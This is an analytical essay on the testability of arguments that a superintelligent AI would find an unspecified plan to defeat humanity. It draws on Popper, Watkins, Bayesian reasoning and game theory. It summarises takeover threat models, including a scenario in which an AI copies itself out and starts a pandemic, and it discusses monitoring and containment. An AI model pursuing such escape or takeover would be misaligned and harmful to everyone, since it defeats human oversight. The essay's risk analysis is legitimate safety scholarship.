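# Can "a superintelligence would find a way" be tested? Arguments from unspecified plans and their weight as evidence

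## What is claimed, and what the objection says

An unspecified-plan argument is an argument that an agent will reach a goal because it is capable enough to find a plan, even though the person making the argument cannot say what the plan is. The best-known examples concern superintelligence, meaning an agent much better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Some researchers expect that a superintelligent AI would win a conflict with humanity, though they do not know how. Critics answer that nobody can test such a claim in advance, so it deserves little belief. Much of the dispute depends on older questions from the philosophy of science and probability theory about what makes a statement testable and how much an untested one should change anyone's opinion.

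Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: "if a superintelligence tries to kill us it will succeed". In the same passage, they write that engineers can test their methods of control only on an AI too weak to kill everyone, and that the methods must then work at the first attempt on one that is strong enough. The former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, in *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know the steps by which humanity would lose. They distinguish "hard calls", predictions that depend on small details, from "easy calls", predictions about where a process ends up. They consider the AI's route a hard call and its victory an easy one, just as nobody can follow the individual molecules of an ice cube in a cup of water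 but anybody can predict that the cube will melt.

*AI can win a conflict against us*, an article on AISafety.info, a website that explains the subject to newcomers, is just as open about the gap: "We don't know how, exactly". It compares the case to facing a chess grandmaster, but adds that such an abstract argument matters only where the space of strategies is large and complex enough to contain surprisingly good ones. The article treats the real world as such a case. Its list of things a superintelligence might do includes making money on financial markets, persuading people, breaking into computers, copying itself and developing weapons, and ends with "Do things we've never thought of at all."

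Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, gives two reasons that help explain why nobody names a plan. A detailed and convincing recipe for killing everyone would be dangerous to publish, and a route that a human can describe in detail does not, by definition, take superhuman intelligence to find. Nielsen believes in the risk, but says that these obstacles would exist whether the worry were well founded or "total baloney". They therefore excuse the lack of a named plan, but they are not evidence that one exists.

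### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. **Existence.** Among the courses of action open to the agent, at least one would reach the goal.
2. **Discovery.** The agent is capable enough to find such a plan.
3. **Execution.** The agent can carry out the plan it finds, against opposition.
4. **Conclusion.** If the agent has the goal, it will reach it.

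The conclusion follows only for an agent that acts on what it finds. Writers on AI risk call such an agent a consequentialist. *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on mathematics and AI, defines the reasoning involved as taking an action because one forecasts that it will lead to an outcome one prefers. The term is unrelated to the moral theory of the same name and does not imply feelings or consciousness. Arbital gives the example of a chess program that searches many moves ahead, which is a consequentialist within its narrow domain.

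Each premise can fail while the others hold. To separate existence from discovery, Nielsen imagines asking an all-knowing oracle whether there is a simple recipe by which a bright teenager, with $10,000 and a month's work, could build a device that destroys the world. The answer depends on the laws of physics and present technology, not on AI. If the answer is yes, the next question is whether a superintelligence could discover the recipe. Nielsen thinks the gap between present human understanding and a complete understanding of the universe is probably very large, so such recipes might exist and stay unknown for a long time, even to an AI far ahead of us. His own hunch is that they exist and that a superintelligence would find them. He separates the two questions partly because people who hear of an AI with godlike powers tend to reply that no AI could do that, and the conversation stops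 before anyone has asked what is physically possible.

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, questions whether a superintelligence could carry out its plan. "Intelligence is not the same as power", he writes. Yudkowsky and Soares spend three chapters on a story in which an AI named Sable steals a copy of itself, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus sees a series of points in the story where somebody could have stopped Sable. AI companies and laboratories could guard their systems better, and cheap language models could watch a stronger model's messages for signs of a plot. He also doubts that an AI could develop new weapons quickly, and he points out that it might face billions of other capable AI agents with reasons to resist it. On these last two points, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a superintelligence would use its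 first experiments to build faster laboratories, and that humans would not know how to keep the other AI agents on their side. Kraus does not show that execution would fail, but he does show that a reader can grant that a brilliant plan exists, and that the AI has thought of it, and still have substantial grounds to dispute whether the AI could carry it out.

None of the premises is about the agent's goal. In the sentence from Yudkowsky and Soares, the word "tries" makes the goal a condition. Adler finds three claims beneath the book's thesis: that a superintelligence built with today's techniques would have goals its makers did not intend, that those goals would be best served without thriving humans, and that it would be capable enough to get its way. Only the third is an unspecified-plan argument. In Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky separates capability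 from goals. He asks the reader to suppose that "for some weird reason" humans keep designing AI systems that try to overthrow them, and then considers only who would win. A person could accept every step of the argument and still think the danger small because they expect that no such AI will want to harm anyone. The argument's three premises would equally support the prediction that a superintelligence with the goal of curing a disease would cure it.

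### The objection and the first replies

A statement is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. The philosopher Karl Popper made this the mark of a scientific theory. In the standard example, "all swans are white" is falsifiable because one black swan would contradict it. "At least one non-white swan exists" is not falsifiable, because however many white swans people see, there may be a non-white one where nobody has looked. Whether a statement is falsifiable is separate from whether it is true. Black swans do exist, so in this example the falsifiable statement is false and the unfalsifiable one is true.

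The objection that arguments for AI risk can't be tested often starts from *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A reader trained on Popper looks for one chain of reasoning to attack, but finds many possible ways to reach superintelligence and many ways it could then lead to disaster. Each time the reader rules one out, another appears, so no amount of evidence is ever enough.

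Defenders have several replies, of uneven quality. One is that the list of scenarios, however long, is finite, so a critic can win by showing that each one is implausible. That seems right about the scenarios in a book, but it does not help with an argument whose list ends in things nobody has thought of, because nobody can examine that item.

Another reply draws a comparison with aircraft. An aeroplane can fail in many ways, and preventing one fatal defect does not prevent the next, yet nobody dismisses safety engineering as unfalsifiable. The comparison does show that "there are many ways for this to go wrong" can be a statement of fact. But engineers can use crash records to estimate how often aeroplanes crash from causes that no one had listed beforehand, and there are no such records for superintelligence.

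Some defenders also say that an argument with many independent supports is stronger than an argument with one, as with the shape of the Earth, which is supported by photographs, the Earth's shadow on the Moon and ships sinking below the horizon. But those supports are observations, while the ways an AI might win are only possibilities, and each adds no more than its own probability to the total probability that an AI wins.

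The most useful reply is that falsification is too strict a standard, because evidence rarely refutes a theory outright. It usually makes the theory somewhat more or less probable, and people who disagree can often say beforehand which observations would support which side. In one online exchange, a critic who began with the hydra complaint came to accept this view, but then asked how much counterevidence could ever justify risking extinction. After some worked examples, he conceded that he had confused what to believe with what to do. An enormous possible loss may justify precautions even when its probability is small, but the size of the loss doesn't make it more probable.

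Bayes' rule makes "somewhat more or less probable" exact. It is simplest in terms of odds, where odds of 4 to 1 mean a probability of four in five. The University of Dundee's *Bayes' rule*, a text for forensic scientists, gives it as a product:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the hypothesis is true before the observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

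Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives an everyday example in which one member of a couple, Andrew or Betty, will collect you from the airport. You have no idea which, so the prior odds of Betty to Andrew are 1 to 1. You then see their blue car, which Andrew is twice as likely to drive (1 to 2). The driver honks, which Betty is four times as likely to do (4 to 1). The car was there before you, which is twice as likely with Betty (2 to 1). If the three clues are independent, you can multiply the ratios, which gives odds of 8 to 2 for Betty, a probability of 80 percent.

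Those clues falsify neither hypothesis, since Andrew can honk and Betty can take the blue car, but you have still learned a good deal from them. Under the rule, an observation is uninformative when it is equally probable on either hypothesis, because the ratio is then 1 and the odds don't change. If nobody can derive anything distinctive from a theory about what we will see next, every observation is uninformative in this way, which is a worse defect than being hard to refute outright.

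### Four complaints under one word

People who call the superintelligence claim unfalsifiable may be making any of four complaints, and answering one usually doesn't answer the others.

In its strict sense, "unfalsifiable" describes the form of a statement. "There is some plan that works" has the same form as "there is some non-white swan", and Popper's analysis of such existential statements applies to it. The failure of one plan does not refute the statement, because other plans remain untried. This objection is logical and needs a logical answer. One could add limits on time and means until some observation would contradict the statement, or show that its form alone is not enough to determine whether to believe it.

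The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2017) considers a similar dispute, over whether human technology could produce superintelligence by 2100. In his account, two colleagues in Gothenburg, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, treated "it could not" as the default, to be given up only when someone built a superintelligence. Haggstrom imagines an opponent who argues the reverse, that if superintelligence is out of reach there must be a provable obstacle, and that we should assume there is none until somebody exhibits it. He finds both demands equally arbitrary. In the dispute over unspecified plans, the critic likewise says "name one" and the defender says "prove there is none". The parallel is limited, because Haggstrom's hypotheses concern a fixed date and will be largely settled when it arrives, while the bare claim that a plan exists has no date.

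Someone may suspect instead that the claim is true by definition. If "superintelligence" just means an agent that gets whatever it aims at, then it will succeed, but we learn nothing from the claim about any machine that anyone might build. Yudkowsky and Soares, as Adler quotes them, mean a machine that "exceeds every human at almost every mental task", which leaves open whether it wins. Yet they also count "steering", or finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome, as half of intelligence, which nearly builds the discovery premise into the definition. AISafety.info goes further and counts any traits that go into making effective decisions as intelligence. The more of the conclusion a writer puts into the definition, the less reason there is to think that a given AI fits it, however good that AI is at mathematics or programming.

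Many critics object that nobody can, in practice, run the test before the event. A government can explode one nuclear bomb in a desert and work out from it what hundreds would do to cities. With superintelligence, the decisive test would be the catastrophe itself. *When is unfalsifiable implies false incorrect*, a question on an online forum, invites readers to imagine people who have spent their whole lives in an underground bunker. They see things fall, but they never see two objects attract each other. Newton's theory of gravity would seem stranger and more complicated to them than "things just fall down", and they could not realistically check its predictions, yet it would be true. So a claim may be untestable only because of the circumstances of the people considering it. But the example gives the bunker dwellers no good reason to believe Newton, and they would have had none otherwise.

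Answering this complaint requires indirect evidence, from trials of single premises or of weaker agents in smaller contests. How much we can learn from such trials depends on how abruptly AI becomes dangerous. Kraus doubts that there must be a clean break between systems weak enough to study safely and systems past the point of no return. If there is a long middle stretch, failed and half-successful attempts by weaker AIs would bear directly on execution, but we would learn much less from them if the break is sharp.

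The remaining objection is that the claim can be tested but has little evidence behind it. deBoer, in *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*, calls every part of the runaway-AI story "speculative at best", which is a judgement about evidence rather than logical form. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this objection alongside the charge of unfalsifiability, although the two are hard to reconcile, since evidence can hardly count against a theory that is compatible with anything. Only evidence can answer this objection, and the sceptic needs some too. When Dubhashi likened worry about AI to the fear that the particle collider at CERN would produce a black hole and destroy the world, Haggstrom replied that the physicists Giddings and Mangano had given strong arguments that this was improbable. He knew of no comparable arguments about superintelligence,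 only people with a hunch that the risk was small.

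## Whether the claim can be falsified

The claim "there is some plan that would work" is an existential statement with no limit on where or when, like "at least one non-white swan exists". One success would verify it, but no number of failures would refute it. Banno (2020), in the forum discussion *Confirmable and influential Metaphysics*, describes such statements as typical of conspiracy theories. If someone believes there is a flying saucer in an American military base, and investigators search every base they know of, the believer can answer that the saucer is in a secret one.

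### The spell that summons the Devil

Popper's own example, from *Conjectures and Refutations*, is absurd. Pelle's *Karl Popper* (2019), a philosophy forum thread, reproduces the passage. Popper supposes that there is a finite sequence of Latin elegiac couplets (pairs of verse lines in a fixed metre) which, if pronounced in the right way at a certain time and place, is immediately followed by the appearance of the Devil as "a man-like creature with two small horns and one cloven hoof".

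One successful recital would prove that some couplets summon the Devil. But if a scholar recites a thousand couplets and nothing happens, the claim is not refuted, because there are other couplets, other ways to pronounce them, and other times and places to try. One appearance of the Devil would refute the opposite claim, that no such couplets exist, but no amount of reciting could prove it.

An existential statement becomes checkable when it specifies where to look. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that the statements Popper allowed to refute a scientific law have the form "There is an X at Y". "There is a perpetual motion machine in this region" can contradict the law of conservation of energy because people can search the region, whereas "There is a perpetual motion machine somewhere" doesn't specify where to search.

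Popper then adds that the statement about the Devil is formally very probable. In an infinite or sufficiently large universe, he says, such statements are "almost logically true", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. To see why, suppose that each recitation has an independent one-in-a-million chance of success. With ten million recitations, the chance that at least one succeeds is

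1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000 ≈ 0.99995

and it approaches 1 as the number grows. Popper says that no observation could ever reduce this probability. He still thinks that the statement is false, and he concludes that high formal probability is no reason to accept it. Because he classes the statement as non-empirical, he can reject it on grounds other than observation.

Popper discusses those grounds elsewhere in the book, with the example of a Latin formula that cures all diseases. Nobody can prove there isn't one, but everything we know about diseases makes it unlikely. He also recommends asking what problem an irrefutable theory is supposed to solve, whether it solves that problem better than its rivals, and whether it conflicts with other theories we need.

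Someone who prefers to reason with probabilities can reply that the calculation depends on its starting assumption. Nothing we know about speech suggests that each recitation has an independent chance of producing a devil. And if the assumption did hold, the statement would be true without giving anyone a usable spell. A participant in Pelle's thread suggests, for example, that in a large enough universe, particles might by chance form a horned creature just after someone had finished a verse.

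Among all the sequences of keystrokes that an AI could send, there may well be one that would ruin its opponents through a freak chain of accidents. In that sense, the existence premise is very easy to defend. But the AI must find that sequence among an astronomical number of useless ones without trying them all, so defending the existence premise this way makes the discovery premise much harder to defend.

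### A way round every obstacle

People rarely argue about a single plan. A critic points out that the AI would be on a computer with no network connection, and a defender replies that it would find a way round that. The critic names another obstacle and gets the same reply. The defender's general claim is "for every obstacle there is some way round it", which is an all-and-some statement. Nobody could verify it, because that would mean checking every obstacle, or refute it, because someone may yet find a way round an obstacle that has held so far.

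J. W. N. Watkins, a follower of Popper, analysed statements of this form in *Between Analytic and Empirical* (1957). One of his main examples is "every substance is soluble in some solvent". Finding that a substance resists every liquid tried so far doesn't show that it is insoluble.

Watkins compares such claims to the claim that a house is haunted. Someone who sits up all night, hears rustling and thinks he sees a moving shape has confirmed the claim to some extent, though there are other explanations. But if he notices nothing, he hasn't refuted it, since ghosts are often invisible. Watkins therefore calls the grander claims of this type "haunted-universe doctrines". Determinism is one of them, because each newly discovered law of nature seems to support it, while a determinist can always say that an apparently lawless event follows a law we don't yet know. People can treat the claim about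 obstacles in the same way, by counting each clever escape in its favour and explaining each failure by saying that the AI was not yet capable enough.

Watkins thinks confirmation of this kind is spurious. To find out whether all swans are white, he says, you should ask the keeper of a swannery whether he has ever seen one that wasn't white, not how many white ones he has seen. Favourable cases count only if they come from a test that could have gone the other way. By this standard, a collection of stories about AI systems that got past their restrictions gives little support to the general claim unless the collector also recorded the restrictions that held.

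Watkins does not conclude that such doctrines are meaningless or arbitrary. "Everybody has a mother" is also an all-and-some statement, but it becomes testable once we add that an umbilical cord joined each person to her. "Everybody has a soul-mate somewhere" includes no directions for finding one. The two statements differ only in how precisely they specify the relation, so it would be strange to call one meaningful and the other meaningless. The doctrine about solvents is also either true or false, even if no observation can decide which. It could be true even if nobody had ever seen gold dissolve, but not if gold is insoluble. Watkins holds that people can have "reasonable but untestable" opinions about such matters, though these are less reliable than well-tested scientific theories. In a later paper he likened assessing such a doctrine to judging a man's character rather than the legality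 of his acts.

The point about gold shows how evidence can bear indirectly on the claim about obstacles. Taken literally, that claim contradicts the very well-tested law that no machine gives out more energy than it takes in. An agent whose goal required a machine that broke this law could not get round the obstacle. A defender must therefore mean something narrower, presumably the obstacles that humans could put in an AI's way. Critics can't use the same method against the narrower claim, because they have no well-tested law about how far people can contain an agent cleverer than themselves.

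### A counterexample from economics

Watkins thought that all-and-some statements could not be refuted unless someone narrowed them, as in the example of mothers. Mongin's *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?* (1986) shows that this is too strong. In 1981 the economist L. Boland had used Watkins's analysis to defend a basic assumption of standard economics, which he stated as "For all decision makers there is something they maximize". He argued that its logical form made it irrefutable.

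Mongin restates the assumption exactly: for every consumer there exists a continuous function V that represents the consumer's preferences. In other words, V gives each basket of goods a number, and one basket is at least as good as another for that consumer exactly when its number is at least as high. This is an all-and-some statement with no limits of place or time, yet three choices can refute it. Suppose that a consumer strictly prefers apples to bananas, finds bananas at least as good as cherries, and finds cherries at least as good as apples. Then

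V(apples) > V(bananas) ≥ V(cherries) ≥ V(apples)

so V(apples) would have to be greater than itself, and no function can satisfy that.

When a liquid fails to dissolve a substance, chemists can rule out only that liquid, but a circle of preferences rules out every possible utility function, including those no economist has thought of.

Mongin's own, more formal diagnosis is that solvents and unicorns are individual things, while V is a function, and statements that a function exists belong to second-order logic. He shows that replacing "there exists a function" with a name for the function turns such a statement into an ordinary universal one, which observations may refute. He suggests that Watkins's view can still hold if it is limited to statements about individual things.

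The claim about plans is also about a function, because a strategy in game theory assigns a move to every situation that a player might face. But this alone doesn't make the claim refutable. Mongin also shows that the requirement that V be continuous is an all-and-some statement that no finite set of observations can contradict. Refuting "there is a winning strategy" requires a result that rules out all strategies together, so the failure of one strategy isn't enough. Mathematicians can sometimes prove such a result for a game with fixed rules, just as they can sometimes prove that a winning strategy exists.

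The order of "every" and "some" also affects whether a claim can be refuted. Mongin discusses an example from the economist Herbert Simon in which x and y are measured quantities. The claim "there is some number k such that, for every observation, y = kx" is easy to refute. If x is 1, 2 and 3 while y is 2, 4 and 9, the ratios y/x are 2, 2 and 3, so no single k fits. The claim "for every observation there is some k such that y = kx" fits these numbers and practically any others, because k can differ for each observation.

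Arguments about AI often confuse "for every defence there is a plan that beats it" with the much stronger claim that "there is a plan that beats every defence". In rock-paper-scissors, every move loses to some other move, but no move beats all the others. Knowing this helps a player only if she can see her opponent's move before choosing her own. So even if there is a way round every obstacle, an agent may not get past the ones it meets. It also has to learn what they are in time, and have a way round that works against all of them together.

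### Premises that are testable only together

Hempel (1958), in *Empirical Statements And Falsifiability*, made another objection to Watkins. He agreed that most all-and-some statements are not falsifiable alone, but argued that some become falsifiable in a wider sense when combined with a further hypothesis. Segal (2023), in *∀ or ∃?*, gives an example from the theory of choice under risk.

Segal begins with the independence axiom, which requires that a person who prefers one lottery to another keep that preference when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third lottery. A single proportion at which the preference reverses refutes the axiom. Segal replaces it with a much weaker requirement, that if a person is indifferent between two lotteries, there is at least one proportion at which she is also indifferent between the mixtures. No experiment can refute this, because experimenters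 can test only finitely many of the infinitely many proportions. Continuity, which roughly means that small changes in a lottery don't cause sudden jumps in preference, is also irrefutable. Yet Segal proves that for people who prefer better chances of higher prizes, these two irrefutable requirements together imply the independence axiom. Experiments can refute that axiom, and some have found people violating it.

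The premises of the unspecified-plan argument can combine in a similar way. Suppose someone claims that a winning plan exists, that the agent will find one within a month if there is one, and that it will carry out any plan it finds within another month. If the agent finds nothing, the first premise may still be true because the agent may have missed the plan, and the second may still be true because there may have been no plan to find. But the three premises together imply success within two months, so if the agent tries and has not succeeded by then, at least one of them is false.

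The failure doesn't show which premise is false. Watkins quotes the physicist Pierre Duhem's point that a failed experiment shows there is an error somewhere among the assumptions behind the prediction, but not where. A defender can therefore give up the discovery or execution premise and keep the existence premise after any number of failures. That may be reasonable, but the defender can then no longer use the existence premise to predict that the agent will win.

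### Is it true by definition?

If "superintelligent" means "always finds a way", then "a superintelligence would find a way" is true by definition and gives no information about any actual machine. If a machine fails, we learn only that it wasn't superintelligent.

The dispute then moves to whether such an agent is possible. The essay *Superintelligence is a free lunch* criticises what it calls the "deistic" view, which puts intelligence on a single scale from rocks to god-like AI. The essay objects that this view assumes the possibility of omniscience, or at least of something humans couldn't distinguish from it. Anyone who starts with that assumption has accepted the discovery premise without an argument.

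If we define a superintelligence comparatively, as an agent much better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, the claim has content because one can deny it without contradiction. A doctor may be far better than every colleague at diagnosis and treatment and still lose a patient whose disease has no cure. Similarly, an AI could outperform every human at mathematics, engineering and persuasion and still fail to defeat humanity, because no available plan would work or because it lacked the means to carry one out.

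If people's only evidence that an agent is superintelligent is that it won, their reasoning is circular. If they can establish that it is superintelligent beforehand, using tests in other fields, then it might still lose. Some people switch between the meanings without noticing. They use the comparative definition to argue that companies will soon build a superintelligence, since companies plausibly could build an AI that beats humans at most tasks. Then they use the stronger meaning to argue that it couldn't lose. To connect the two, they would need evidence for the disputed claim that being much better than humans is enough to win.

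Defining a superintelligence comparatively, as an agent much better than humans, keeps the claim from being empty but doesn't make it falsifiable. "An agent much better than humans would find a way" is still unfalsifiable because it sets no limit on what counts as a way.

### Making the claim falsifiable in steps

Watkins uses the example of a mermaid to show what adding limits achieves. If a mermaid exists in a region you can search completely, you are certain to see her. If you can search only a random tenth of the region, your chance is one in ten. As the region grows, the chance shrinks, and if the region has no boundaries, it is zero.

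Bayes' rule gives the effect of a failed search on belief. Suppose you start with even odds that a mermaid is in the region. If you search a tenth of it and see nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.9, and your probability falls from 50 to about 47 percent. If you search nine tenths, the ratio is 0.1 and the probability falls to about 9 percent. A complete search brings it to zero, which is strict falsification. If the region has no boundaries, the ratio is 1, and you learn nothing however long you search. Claims can therefore be more or less testable, and each limit someone adds to a claim brings it closer to being strictly falsifiable.

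The same can be done for a claim about AI. The table starts with a familiar claim about computer security and adds one limit at a time, keeping the earlier ones.

| Limit added | The claim now | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| None | A superintelligence would find a way past any security. | Nothing. After a failure, defenders can say that the machine was no superintelligence, or that it needed longer. |
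| Agent | Model M, which has already beaten the best human specialists on an agreed list of tests, would find a way past any security. | Still nothing. Nobody can now deny that M qualifies, but nobody has agreed on what counts as getting past. |
| Goal | M would give a referee the random 40-digit number stored on a particular computer. | Only something that closes every route at once, such as the loss of the sole copy of the number before M has read it. |
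| Resources | M would do so with one server, an internet connection and $1,000. | Also a demonstration that these means are insufficient, for instance because nothing M can buy or contact has any link to the computer. |
| Opposition | M would do so against five professional defenders who expect it and who must keep the computer online. | Also a proof that the defenders have closed every route open to M. Failed attempts alone still refute nothing. |
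| Deadline | M would do so by noon on the thirtieth day. | The referee does not have the correct number at noon on the thirtieth day. |

Failure alone can refute the claim only if the claim sets a deadline. Watkins makes the same point about a researcher looking for a cure. No number of failed attempts can refute "a cure exists", but three years of hard research without success would refute "three years' hard research would find a cure". He adds that a stubborn researcher sometimes does more for science than a sensible one who gives up.

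The other limits prevent people from explaining the failure away. Until the defenders are specified, for example, it isn't clear whether M must beat every defence or just some defence. And if the defenders could take the computer offline, they might win without showing anything about M's abilities.

People also need to settle the rules in advance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper insisted that scientists agree beforehand on which observations would refute a theory. He also accepted that in practice a single contrary result is seldom enough to refute one, because observers make mistakes. In this trial, the referee might copy the number wrongly, or M might not have tried. The claim is only about agents that have the goal, so the organisers would need some evidence that M tried.

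A more cautious defender might say that M has a 90 percent chance of success. One failure wouldn't refute that, but repeated trials could provide strong evidence against it. If the defender were right, the probability of M failing in five or more of ten independent trials would be about 1 in 600.

The bounded claim implies the bare one, since M's success would show that some plan works, but the reverse does not hold. If M fails, a defender can consistently say that a better model would have succeeded, or that the same model would have succeeded in sixty days. That is a legitimate new claim if it has a new deadline. According to the encyclopedia, Popper objected that Marxism began with real predictions, but its followers added assumptions to protect it whenever those predictions failed. People who believe in unspecified plans risk doing the same if they make a new excuse after every failed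 trial.

In principle, someone could make the largest claim falsifiable in the same way, by naming an AI system, the computers it controls, the governments that oppose it and the year by which it will have taken power. But that test would be too dangerous to run. People have settled several smaller, bounded versions of the claim with bets and matches.

### Who has to prove what

Some critics go further and treat the bare claim as false until somebody proves it. Häggström calls this habit "vulgopopperianism". He defines a vulgopopperian as someone who knows a moderate amount about Popper and is fond of the asymmetry in the swan example. Whenever two hypotheses compete, such a person finds some asymmetry that puts nearly the whole burden of proof on the one they dislike, and assumes the other is true until the disliked one is conclusively proved.

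Häggström's example is the Gothenburg dispute over superintelligence by 2100. One proposal, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, was to scan a human brain and copy its computational structure onto faster hardware. According to Häggström, his two opponents mentioned one possible complication and then dismissed the proposal as a "mere logical possibility". He imagines an equally biased opponent on the other side, who would want something like a mathematical proof that the only way to find a design for superintelligence is to search blindly through a set of possibilities as large as the Library of Babel, the imaginary library that contains every possible book.

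Häggström is right that an unfalsifiable claim isn't necessarily false, and Popper would have agreed. Popper noted that determinism and its denial are both irrefutable but can't both be true, so a claim's irrefutability doesn't show whether it is true. His criterion separates science from other kinds of thought, and both include true statements.

The reply is weaker against a critic of the bare claim about plans, which has no date attached. The critic can fairly say that "some plan would work" and "no plan would work" differ as the swan statements do, because one success would refute the second and nothing could refute the first. But being easy to refute doesn't make a statement probable. For Popper, a universal claim is corroborated by surviving serious attempts to refute it, and nobody has seen a superintelligence try to defeat humanity and fail. Humanity has survived every weaker opponent,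 but that record is rather like the swannery keeper's count of white swans.

An equal burden of proof also does not mean an equal probability. When a commenter on Häggström's post accused him of keeping to a "locked-in position", he replied that the commenter, not he, had a strong opinion about which hypothesis was true. Someone who is undecided can use his argument against the claim that the sceptical answer wins by default. The argument does not support Yudkowsky and Soares's much stronger claim that a superintelligence that tries to kill us will succeed.

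Whether to believe the bare claim therefore depends on what we know about the field in which the plan would have to work. Popper's irrefutable statements include "there exists a completely effective cure for cancer" and the one about the magical Latin formula. They have the same logical form, but the statement about cancer is far more credible, because doctors have cured other diseases with chemical compounds and nobody has cured one with a verse.

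## Whether a successful plan exists

For some games, mathematicians have proved that a winning plan exists even though they cannot say what it is. Critics of the existence premise often demand a specific plan, but someone can know that a plan exists without being able to name it.

### A winning move that nobody can name

Two people play Chomp with a rectangular bar of chocolate whose bottom left square is poisoned. They take turns choosing a square and eating whatever remains of the rectangle from that square to the bar's top right corner. Whoever eats the poisoned square loses. On any bar with more than one square, the first player can force a win.

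The proof in *Hanf numbers for poset games* (2025) begins with Zermelo's theorem, by which one of the two players in a game like this must have a winning strategy. We can show this by working backwards from the end of the game. A player who faces only the poisoned square has lost. Any other position is won for the player to move if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and lost if no move does. Because the game is finite, every position, including the full bar, is either won or lost.

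It remains to show that the full bar is won for the player who opens.

1. Suppose the first player eats only the top right square.
2. If this leaves the second player in a lost position, it was a winning move.
3. If not, the second player has a winning reply, which is to choose some square x and eat everything from there to the top right corner.
4. That rectangle includes the top right square, so the bar now looks exactly as it would if the first player had chosen x at the start.
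5. The first player could therefore have opened with x and put the second player in the lost position.

Either way, a winning opening exists. Mathematicians call this argument strategy stealing, because the first player opens with the reply that would have beaten her.

The proof doesn't identify a winning opening. On a bar with two rows, eating the top right square wins. On a square bar, the first player should choose the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves an L with two equal arms, and then copy each of her opponent's moves on the other arm. For three rows, *Unique Winning Opening Move in Three-Row Chomp* (2026) proves that exactly one opening wins. Beyond such special cases, people rely on computers. Padhi (2026), in *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics*, worked with Anthropic's model Claude and found that the 10-by-42 bar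 has exactly three winning openings, out of 419 that don't lose at once. Padhi's method labels positions by working backwards, and a bar of that size has about 16 billion of them. The proof that the first player can win also applies to a 100-by-101 bar, which has about 2 × 10^59 positions, far too many to label.

Bodwin and Grossman (2019), in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, asked whether there might be a quick way to get from such a proof to the winning move. They showed that finding a winning move is PSPACE-hard for a broad class of games that includes Chomp, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They didn't show this for rectangular bars in particular, but *Combinatorial Game Complexity* (2015) notes that nobody has a fast method for those either.

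Strategy stealing of this kind needs four things:

- The game must be finite, so that one can label the positions by working backwards.
- Both players must see the whole position, and chance must play no part. Rock-paper-scissors doesn't qualify, because the players choose at the same time.
- There must be no draws. If draws are possible, the argument shows at most that the second player cannot force a win.
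- The first player must have an opening that every possible reply would have included, so that she can copy the reply.

A bar with two rows that extend to the right forever shows why the last condition matters. It has no top right square, so the opener has no harmless first bite. *Transfinite Chomp*, by Huddleston and Shurman, lists it among the positions that the second player wins. If the opener leaves a finite number of full columns, the second player eats the top right square. If the opener shortens only the top row, the second player cuts the bottom row to one square more than the top. Either way, the opener is left with two rows that differ by one square, which is a losing position.

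A conflict between an AI and humanity doesn't clearly meet any of the four conditions. Each side would hide things from the other, luck would matter, the result might be a stalemate, and the AI couldn't copy whatever humans did in reply. So strategy stealing can't prove that an AI has a winning plan. Chomp shows that the claim "a winning plan exists, but I can't tell you what it is" can be fully justified, but the justification comes from the structure of the game, not the first player's intelligence. The same proof shows that the second player, however intelligent, has no plan that beats perfect play.

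### Perfect opponents and real ones

In most games nobody has such a shortcut, and mathematicians must search the positions or leave the matter open.

| Game | What mathematicians have proved | Does anyone know the moves? |
|---|---|---|
| Chomp, large bars in general | The first player can force a win. | No |
| Connect Four | The first player can force a win. | Yes |
| Tic-tac-toe | Each player can force a draw. | Yes |
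| Checkers | Each player can force a draw. | Yes |
| Chess | Either one side can force a win or both can force a draw. | No, and nobody has proved which of these is true. |

In tic-tac-toe, a superintelligence that keeps to the rules will never beat an opponent who makes no mistakes, because no winning plan exists against such an opponent.

Chess is finite, because its rules end games that go on too long, and both players see the whole board. Working backwards from the final positions would in principle show whether either player can force a win, but there are far too many positions to do this. Strategy stealing doesn't settle the question either. White has no opening move whose effect every reply would also have, and an extra move can do harm, since players sometimes lose only because they have to move. Bodwin and Grossman describe how to turn any game without draws into one where a winning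 plan must exist, by letting one player choose which side to take. If we counted every drawn game of chess as a win for Black, the player who chose sides could force a win, but nobody knows which side she should choose.

These results all assume a perfect opponent. A good tic-tac-toe player often beats a child, although no strategy forces a win. "A plan that would work" may mean a plan that beats every possible defence, or only one that beats the defence this opponent will actually put up. The unspecified-plan argument needs only the weaker meaning, because humans don't defend themselves perfectly. The existence premise is therefore easier to satisfy than a theorem about forced wins would suggest, but it also depends on how well people defend themselves, which they can change. A plan that relies on a flaw in today's computer security may stop working once engineers repair the flaw.

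### Rich domains

The usual argument that a winning plan exists is that the real world offers many more options than a board game. Yudkowsky calls a domain "rich", relative to our own intelligence, to the extent that its possible strategies are too numerous and irregular for us to search for all the best ones, and that we can't easily prove, from what we know about how the domain works, that an event or goal is impossible.

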